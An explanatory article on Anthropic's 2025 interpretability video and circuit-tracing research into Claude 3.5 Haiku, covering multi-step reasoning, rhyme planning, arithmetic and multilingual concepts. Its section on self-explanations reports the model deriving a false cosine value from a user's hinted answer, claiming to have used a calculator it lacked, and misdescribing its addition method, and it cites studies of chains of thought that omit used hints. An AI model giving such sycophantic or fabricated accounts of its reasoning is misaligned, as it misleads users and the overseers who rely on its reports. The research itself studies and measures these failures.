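# Anthropic's 2025 video on how AI models think: what circuit tracing showed and what it could not explain

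## What is the video about, and how does circuit tracing work?

"Interpretability: Understanding how AI models think" is a 59-minute video that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, published on 15 August 2025. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the network in between. In the video, Anthropic interpretability researchers Josh Batson, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen discuss their methods and findings with Stuart Ritchie of the company's research communications team.

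None of the three began in interpretability. Batson trained in pure mathematics, then worked on genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, according to the host who introduced Batson's Stanford lecture on the same research, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey came from neuroscience, according to *Decoding AI Minds*, a written summary of the video. In a later Niskanen Center podcast, *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey*, Lindsey describes leading a "model psych" team at Anthropic. Ameisen wrote an O'Reilly book on building machine learning applications.

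Ritchie opens by asking what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. According to another summary, *Anthropic Discussion about how LLM think*, Ritchie offers three options: a glorified autocomplete, a kind of internet search engine, or something that thinks, maybe even as a person does. Ritchie adds that nobody really knows. One answer, from Anthropic's article *persona selection model*, is that the user is talking to a character, the Assistant, whose replies the network simulates. Most of the video is about how the network arrives at each word of those replies, which this answer doesn't explain.

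The evidence comes from two papers that Anthropic released on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024. Batson is a core contributor to both papers.

### Why the researchers speak of biology

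A language model learns its behaviour in training instead of being programmed by hand. Engineers choose an architecture, fill it with random numbers, and run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word of a text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which announced the two papers, describes the strategies a model acquires this way as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Batson said on the Lawfare podcast that because no one programmed the models, "we don't know what strategies they've learned".

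This is why the researchers compare their work to biology. Evolution is a simple process that produces intricate organisms, and biologists study the organisms directly. In the Stanford lecture, Batson described models as "grown, not built": the architecture is a scaffold, the data are the nutrients, and the training objective is the sun the model grows towards. *Anthropic Discussion about how LLM think* reports that Lindsey extends the comparison in the video. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but they don't spend their days thinking about that. They have other goals and ideas, which evolution produced because they helped people survive and reproduce. Similarly, training a model to predict the next word can produce intermediate goals and abstractions inside it. Saying that a model "only predicts the next word" therefore describes what it was selected for but doesn't explain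 how it does it.

The comparison with biology is imperfect, and some of the differences help the researchers. A neuroscientist can record from a small part of one brain, whereas Anthropic's team can read and alter any part of a model and run the same experiment on thousands of identical copies. Biologists, however, know what a cell is, while Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking their comparison of a model's features to cells literally because the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". In *Interpretability*, an August 2026 talk, Batson (2026) still compared trained networks to biological systems and said that the field lacks a strong theory of what in the data, the model and the training gives rise to the structures inside.

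### Tokens, layers and neurons

An example from the second paper illustrates the whole method. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin", to which it assigns a probability of 98%. A person would get there in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model may take the same steps, or it may have memorised the ending of a very similar sentence in its training data. The answer is "Austin" either way, so finding out which happened requires looking inside the model.

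The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds its results to it. Attention layers move information between token positions. Without them, nothing about "Dallas" could reach the final "is", where the model chooses the next token. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within each position, using large collections of simple units called neurons. At the end, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

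Searching for single neurons that represent concepts worked much less well in language models than in image models, where researchers found neurons for cars, eyes and edges. A Texas step is therefore hard to find by looking for a neuron that becomes active whenever Texas is the topic. Batson showed the Stanford audience the texts that activate one neuron of a language model, which included code, Chinese, mathematics and something about Socrates and hemlock. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Both papers attribute this to superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

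If so, the units to look for are patterns across neurons. Anthropic's team had already made some progress with this idea before 2025. They guessed that a model uses only a few concepts at any one token, and they trained a simple network to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. One feature in the earlier model Claude 3 Sonnet became active when the Golden Gate Bridge was named in English or another language, when the input was a picture of the bridge, and even when a text mentioned driving from San Francisco to Marin, a trip that crosses it. Batson found this unsatisfying because it showed that the model represents the bridge, but not how the model recognised it or what the model then did with that information. Circuit tracing is an attempt to find those connections.

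### Building the replacement model

The central tool is a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the model's MLP layers that is made of features instead of neurons. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the output of the original MLP there. An encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

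Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the pattern that one feature detects. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, which leaves most features completely inactive on any given token. A decoder then reconstructs what the MLP would have produced:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum is the "cross-layer" part. The reconstruction at layer 10 uses features from layer 10 and every earlier layer. A feature that reads from layer 3 can therefore write to layer 3 and all later layers.

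Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first measures how badly the reconstruction misses:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\rVert^2$$

The second charges for every feature in use:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features of a layer, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ collects all the decoder weights of feature $i$. Because tanh levels off at 1, at a rate set by the constant $c$, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The constant $\lambda$ weights the sparsity penalty against the reconstruction loss. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but a worse reconstruction.

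The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, which leaves a lot unexplained.

Letting features write to many layers makes explanations much shorter, because models often repeat the same features across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a simpler tool with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. But if the original model does pass the concept along step by step, the substitute has a different causal structure from the original.

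Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces the replacement model, which on its own is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the copy's most likely next token matched the original's for a small 18-layer research model, using varied prompts and leaving out tokens that were too easy to predict. The best version matched half the time. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

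The researchers therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt they study, called the local replacement model. At every layer and position, they record the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction, and add it back in as an error node. They also run the original model once on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, which determine where the attention layers move information, and the scaling factors it uses to normalise its vectors. The copy's outputs then match the original's exactly, and for the Dallas prompt it also gives "Austin" 98%. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to an approximation of a curve near one point, which matches the curve at that point but may diverge from it as soon as you move away.

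### From features to a graph

With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one feature on the input to another is linear, and so it is possible to say exactly how much each contributes. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the strength

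$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well the source's decoder output matches the pattern that the target's encoder detects, after it has travelled along the residual stream and through the frozen attention layers. The total input to a feature, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. For a Texas feature in the Dallas prompt, one can read off how much came from Dallas features, how much from features for the word "state", and how much from error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path that leads back to one stops there. Nor does the graph explain why attention moved information between positions, only what passed along once it did.

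Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $M$. Its square covers all paths of two steps, its cube all paths of three, and the total influence of every node on every other is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

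They then remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings, this typically removes 90% of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. It may still have hundreds of nodes.

Researchers do the remaining steps by hand. They look at the texts on which each feature becomes active and the tokens it makes more likely, give it a label, and group features that play the same role into "supernodes". In the Dallas graph, the "Texas" group contains features for quite different things, including Texas politics and phrases such as "everything's bigger in Texas". The "capital" group includes a feature that responds to the word for a capital city in several languages. One feature in the "say Austin" group becomes active on texts about landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it there because the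 token it promotes most strongly is "Austin". Labelling and grouping depend on judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. As a safeguard, the team fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results of any intervention.

In the finished diagram for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features, with some help from "state" features, activate the Texas group. Separately, the word "capital" activates the "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, these two groups raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through the "say Austin" features. Another edge runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing Texas, so the graph contains both a two-step inference and a shortcut.

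### Testing the Texas step

All of this describes the copy, so to learn about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, the researchers suppress, strengthen or swap features in the original model while it processes the prompt and see what changes. To suppress a group of features in the Dallas prompt, they set its activations to minus two times their normal value, which is a stronger intervention than setting them to zero.

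*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that when researchers suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas and "say Austin" groups became inactive, while "say a capital" stayed nearly as active as before. The model still produced a state capital, but no longer the one for Texas, and its most likely outputs became "Albany" at 34% and "Sacramento" at 33%. When researchers instead suppressed "capital" or "say a capital", the model kept the state but didn't name its capital, and the most likely next token became "Texas".

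The changes in output are better evidence than the effects on other features. The intervention technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of those effects are bound to agree with the graph whatever the original model does. Lindsey and colleagues call the validation "trivial" in those cases.

A more demanding test was to change the intermediate step and leave everything else alone. The team ran the same analysis on a prompt about the state containing Oakland, which gave them a group of California features. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed Texas and switched on California in its place. The model answered "Sacramento", with a probability of 97%. They repeated this with other places, including one that no longer exists:

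| City in the second prompt | Features swapped in for Texas | Strength of the injection | Likeliest output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

According to the blog summary *Interpretability*, the speakers also bring up the California and Byzantine swaps in the video. These results are hard to explain by pure memorisation, because the prompt contained the word "Dallas" throughout, and a model that had only stored the sentence with its ending would have no reason to produce the correct capital of whatever place the researchers inserted. The last three swaps needed a much stronger intervention than the first two. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features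 for a province, a country or an empire fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling a US state. That seems plausible, but the stronger intervention also means that those three results come from a model further from its normal operation.

The researchers selected the Dallas prompt as a success, and their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for this prompt, the two-step path is only part of the explanation. Someone watching the Stanford lecture online asked Batson whether the analysis was overcomplicated, given that words like "Dallas" and "Austin" so often occur together. Batson replied that "Houston" also occurs with "Dallas" and the model does not answer "Houston", so the word "capital" must be playing a part. But Batson also thought that "capital" and "Dallas" would probably be enough to get "Austin", without the word "state".

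## What did the researchers find inside the model?

The Dallas circuit produces a single word. In the video, the researchers also discuss how the model writes a rhyming line and adds two numbers, and whether it has one concept of "small" or a separate one for each language. Besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they mention one that activates on effusive flattery and another that activates on bugs in code.

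### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found evidence that the model planned this line by choosing the last word first and writing towards it. They had expected it to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. On the Lawfare podcast, Batson said that the model had learned to plan ahead here "even though we never told it to do that".

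The team worked backwards from the word "rabbit". In the attribution graph, features on the "it" that ends the first line activate features for rhymes with that sound, which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". Both word features are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The model seems to plan with ordinary word features. A "green" feature that the team found in another poem, for instance, also becomes active wherever a text mentions the colour, even if the writer misspells it.

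When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model write the line again, it tended to end on "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. The planned word affects the middle of the line as well as the end. In the graph for "like" in the original phrase "like a starving rabbit", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. In another test, the team suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

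To test more than that one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. The 70% measures how often the model writes towards a planted word, not how often it plans a rhyme on its own. It may also be slightly too high, because one of the lines the paper counts as a "rabbit" success ends in "hare". The researchers give only a rough estimate of how often the model plans unprompted. They found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words, or the model sometimes improvises.

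### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights or its transcoder. They have tried it on open models, whose weights are public, with mixed results.

In August 2025, the month of the video, Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and reported the results in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early removed that word and changed the ones leading up to it. No feature met both conditions, and the "habit" features mattered only at the last step, as expected if the model was improvising. The same model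 did plan on some programming tasks. In one, it had to write code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" near the end of the instruction. When the researchers suppressed a feature for that "1", the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found signs of planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest with 1 billion parameters, without needing a transcoder. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference while the model processed a new first line. Adding it at the last word of that line shifted the rhyme in every model. This alone is weak evidence of planning, since the model may look back at the altered word only when it needs a rhyme. In a stronger test, they deleted the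 first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Even without the first line to rhyme with, the model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line must have been leading toward it.

Ameisen, one of the speakers in the video, has since co-written a less favourable study, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and makes it write something that leads up to the word (backward planning). In a very small example, a model must already represent "accountant" in some form to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a". Among Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the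 two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the models worse at these cases.

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets, even in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the circuits they traced, the model starts the second line without much of a plan, then retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line when the second is nearly over. Changing the sound features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words before the rhyme didn't make it any more likely. The test could partly explain why the wording had no measured effect, because Hanna and Ameisen kept the intervention on while measuring it. The intervention already pushes the model towards the new rhyme, so a small contribution from the wording would be hard to detect.

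Whether the line break has the special role that it had in Haiku is easier to test. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the model's internal state from one prompt into the other, either at that word or at the line break, and checked which of the two words the second line rhymed with. The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other prompt's rhyme when they copied all layers at once:

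| Model | State copied at the last word | State copied at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B resembles Haiku. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model is more than twice as large. Ma and Rui could also predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models made almost no use of that information. Five pairs of prompts is a small sample, but Maar and colleagues, using a different method, also found a pronounced line-break effect in Gemma-3-27B and one other model, Gemma-2-9B.

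*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original intervention, on four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one setup, a word injected at the line break became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but injecting words did not change the rhyme at the end. Jacopin's method of finding features differed from the original one and could have missed those that carry a plan, so in Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin also copied in the entire state at the line break from a poem with another rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the intervention. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition and not a refutation, which seems right. The evidence for Haiku is still good, but most of the open models that researchers have tested don't store their rhymes at the line break, where Haiku does.

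### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. To work out what each feature does, the team ran 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted where the feature was active. The model's explanation, that it carried the 1, matches neither path.

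In the video, the speakers use the "6 plus 9" feature to argue that the model isn't just reciting sums from memory. The feature also becomes active on texts that contain no explicit addition. One is a table of astronomical observations where a measurement starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry should be minute 45. Another is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature is active just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model is adding last digits. As with the Dallas swaps, a memorised answer wouldn't have changed in this way. The model has, however, memorised the addition table for single digits, as many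 people have.

The same features can also supply an intermediate result. Given "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" in a line of code, the model correctly answers 27. The "4 + 5" features push it towards answering "9", but other features respond to the multiplication that follows. Together, these features activate the steps that use the 9 to get 27.

Researchers don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it identifies the numbers to add. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups also cites work that casts some doubt on the lookup features. In that work, Kantamneni and colleagues found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The graphs don't recover this structure. Transcoder training rewards preserving information but not geometry, so it may split one smooth structure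 into many separate features, each for its own combination of digits. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 36 and 59 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

The review also describes an experiment by the company Goodfire on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire's team again found a collection of rules of thumb. Some promoted larger numbers only when the starting year ended in something close to 11, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The team thought the features were probably narrow because of how transcoders are built.

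### One concept in several languages

In its announcement of the two papers, Anthropic asks whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run side by side or whether the languages have a common core. The speakers argue for a common core. In the main experiment, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, multilingual features for smallness and antonyms lead to features for largeness. Other features track the language of the text, for example from an opening quotation mark in a French sentence, and determine whether the model produces the English, French or Chinese word for "large".

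The team could change each of these parts separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model answered each prompt with a synonym of "small" in that prompt's language. They had to inject the synonym features at six times the normal activation, which is unnaturally strong, but the switch happened at about the same strength in all three languages. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features, also from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the answer's language but not its meaning.

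Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. So the model mostly represented the same concepts each time, but which of them strongly influenced the answer varied. The shared "say large" features act more strongly on the English words for "large", while answers in other languages depend more on additional features for saying a word in that language. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

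They also compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on French and Chinese translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different scripts.

This finding has transferred to other models better than the rhyme result. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and trained transcoders for them. In their 12-layer models, the features were most multilingual in the middle layers, whether English made up 90% of the data or 20%. The pattern was the same in a model trained without English, so the shared concepts can't simply be English ones that the model translates into and out of. A model with only four layers did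 not show the pattern.

### Is this autocomplete, or thinking?

In the video, one of the researchers says that models clearly think, if thinking means combining information and processing it in a sequence of steps that can lead somewhere surprising. The researcher treats whether they think like humans as a separate question, and wants to know when we can use our own experience of thinking to predict what a model will do and when we have to start from scratch. Training on dialogue between people makes a model sound like a person, but the model produces that dialogue through very different mechanisms, which have different limitations. For example, the model adds two numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit at the same time, which few people do.

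Studies of other models give good support to the claim about steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B also goes from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, and that it also has a shortcut, as Haiku does. Much of this work uses a free software library for tracing circuits in open models, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without transcoders, and picked out 23 neurons that fall into the same six groups as Haiku's features. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is surprising because single neurons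 were thought to correspond poorly to concepts.

An "autocomplete" model can still plan, because looking a word ahead can improve even pure next-word prediction. A reader's comment on the copy of Anthropic's announcement at the forum LessWrong gives the example of "astronomer". A model choosing between "a" and "an" predicts better if it has already worked out the noun.

The objection to words like "thinking" and "planning" is that they raise expectations that the evidence doesn't support. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that spends the same time on every token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Maar and colleagues quote this and reply that a rhyme doesn't require principled reasoning, and that people, who are also limited planners, still plan ahead when they speak. Hanna and Ameisen are more concerned with how researchers apply the word "planning".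 In several earlier studies, researchers could predict later text from a model's activity, and took this as evidence of planning. But they could do the same with a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which has nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen would use the word only when an intervention shows that the representation of a later word also affects the text before it. Haiku's "rabbit" couplet meets that standard, but most of the couplets they studied in Qwen-3 don't.

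The speakers partly sympathize with the objection. One admits to constantly projecting a human image onto the model. Another compares the field to biology before anyone knew about cells or DNA, and says researchers lack the right vocabulary, so they borrow analogies and treat the model as a computer program or a little person. This researcher thinks people can read in the paper how the model added two numbers and decide for themselves whether to call that thinking. That seems reasonable for addition. The choice of word matters more for rhyme, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't do what Haiku does at the line break, though anyone who hears that language models plan their rhymes will expect it to.

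## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

In the video, the researchers warn against relying on a model's explanation of how it reached an answer, or on the reasoning it writes along the way. In their main example, a user gives the model a hard maths problem, suggests that the answer is 4, and asks it to double-check. The model writes out some steps and agrees that the answer is 4. In *Interpretability*, Lindsey calls this "bullshitting you with an ulterior motive", the motive being to confirm what the user wanted.

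### Working backwards from the user's answer

In the paper's problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine directly. The user says they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model gives the cosine as 0.8, which leads to that answer. The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.

Lindsey and colleagues traced where the 0.8 came from. Features for the "4" in the user's message and for the coming multiplication by 5 activate a group of features they labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", which makes the model write an 8. The model divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as the cosine.

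When the user suggested no answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The paper calls this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for the truth. The researchers can't rule out a calculation that their method misses. The model might, for example, favour values near 1 and −1, the most likely values for the cosine of a random number. In a third prompt, the model needed the square root of 0.64, which it can compute. The user again suggested an answer, but this time the model got its 8 from the square root of 64 rather than from the hint.

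To check the backwards reasoning, the team suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing "4 / 5 → 0.8" or "say 8" made the model less likely to write an 8, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved it away from 0.8. When the team then changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning in the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion, while in the square root problem the model always computed 8 and reached the correct answer, with some second-guessing. This second test is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the transcoder or on anyone's labels for the features.

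The researchers designed these prompts and had a clear guess about what they would find, so the experiment doesn't show that they could catch such reasoning without this preparation. The graph also can't show what draws the model's attention to the hint. In the video, Batson suggests that the model relies on hints because a speaker's hint is often right in the conversations it learns from, which makes the hint useful for predicting the next word. The same strategy is harmful when a user wants an independent check.

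### Explaining a sum

A model can also misdescribe its work when there is no hint and the answer is correct. The researchers asked Haiku for 36+59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone, where the model estimates the total and looks up the last digit in parallel.

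Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition and to do it in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which usually describe carrying the 1, but it learned to add as training adjusted its internal numbers to improve its predictions. No text in the data describes the resulting method, so the model had no correct explanation to imitate.

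Sometimes the model's explanation is right. In another experiment, the researchers described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Preeclampsia features were active before the word appeared in the conversation. When the team suppressed them, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile system, the other diagnosis it had represented.

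A third explanation is harder to judge. The model recommended asking a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain, and it listed sensible reasons. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it had weighed the competing diagnoses. All three explanations read equally well, so a user who sees only the text can't tell which of them is accurate.

### How often written reasoning leaves something out

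Other researchers have tried to measure how common such mismatches are. Most plant a hint in a question, select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In a 2025 study, Anthropic applied this test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left the hint out, and in some conditions mentioned it only 25% of the time. Anthropic then trained Claude to make better use of its chain of thought on hard maths and coding problems. Faithfulness rose at first, by a relative 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%.

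How often models are found to acknowledge hints depends heavily on whether researchers examine the chain of thought or the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints in 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a wider gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches, but the method is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A person who reads only the answers would miss most of what these models wrote about the hints.

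Measured faithfulness also depends on the judge. In *Lie to Me*, overall faithfulness was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model graded the responses and 82.6% when a separate automated pipeline did. For hints that appeal to the user's opinion, as in the cosine problem, the two results differed by 43 percentage points. Differences between studies are therefore hard to interpret.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In its experiments, small open models received a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option they had not chosen. A model could mention the professor without being influenced, or leave the professor out and still describe the considerations that changed its answer. This is a fair criticism of counting mentions, but it doesn't apply to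 the cosine answer, where the model presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation it hadn't done.

Without planted hints, the rates are much lower. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models rationalise an answer after the fact:

| Model | Rate of after-the-fact rationalisation |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
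| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The model in Anthropic's circuit papers is among the worse performers in this comparison. The best performer often failed to mention planted hints it had used, so a model that leaves out a hint in a test may still report its reasoning fairly honestly on ordinary questions.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it settled on its answer early. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with simple classifiers called linear probes. They found that models trained to follow instructions often determine the answer before they write any reasoning. This is not always a fault, since the model may still give good reasons for its answer.

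*Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* studies a situation closer to the cosine case. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with hints, and their probes could consistently predict the hinted option from the model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues had hoped for automated classifiers like these. A probe takes far less work than an attribution graph, but researchers have to know in advance what they want it to detect.

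### Why a familiar name can produce an invented answer

When a model answers a question or admits that it doesn't know, it also gives an account of its own knowledge. The speakers explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, as failures of this self-assessment.

Early training encourages guessing, because a plausible continuation is a better text prediction than none. When the researchers gave Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an unknown name, it continued with pickleball. When they instead asked about Batkin in a dialogue, the reply was an apology that it could find no record of such a sports figure, because Anthropic's later training had taught the Assistant to decline such questions.

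The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. Features for the dialogue format directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by switching on the "known answer" features for Batkin and suppressing them for Jordan. The model then named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in some cases chess, and sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" for Jordan. Other results fit less well. Switching on the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of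 the mechanism.

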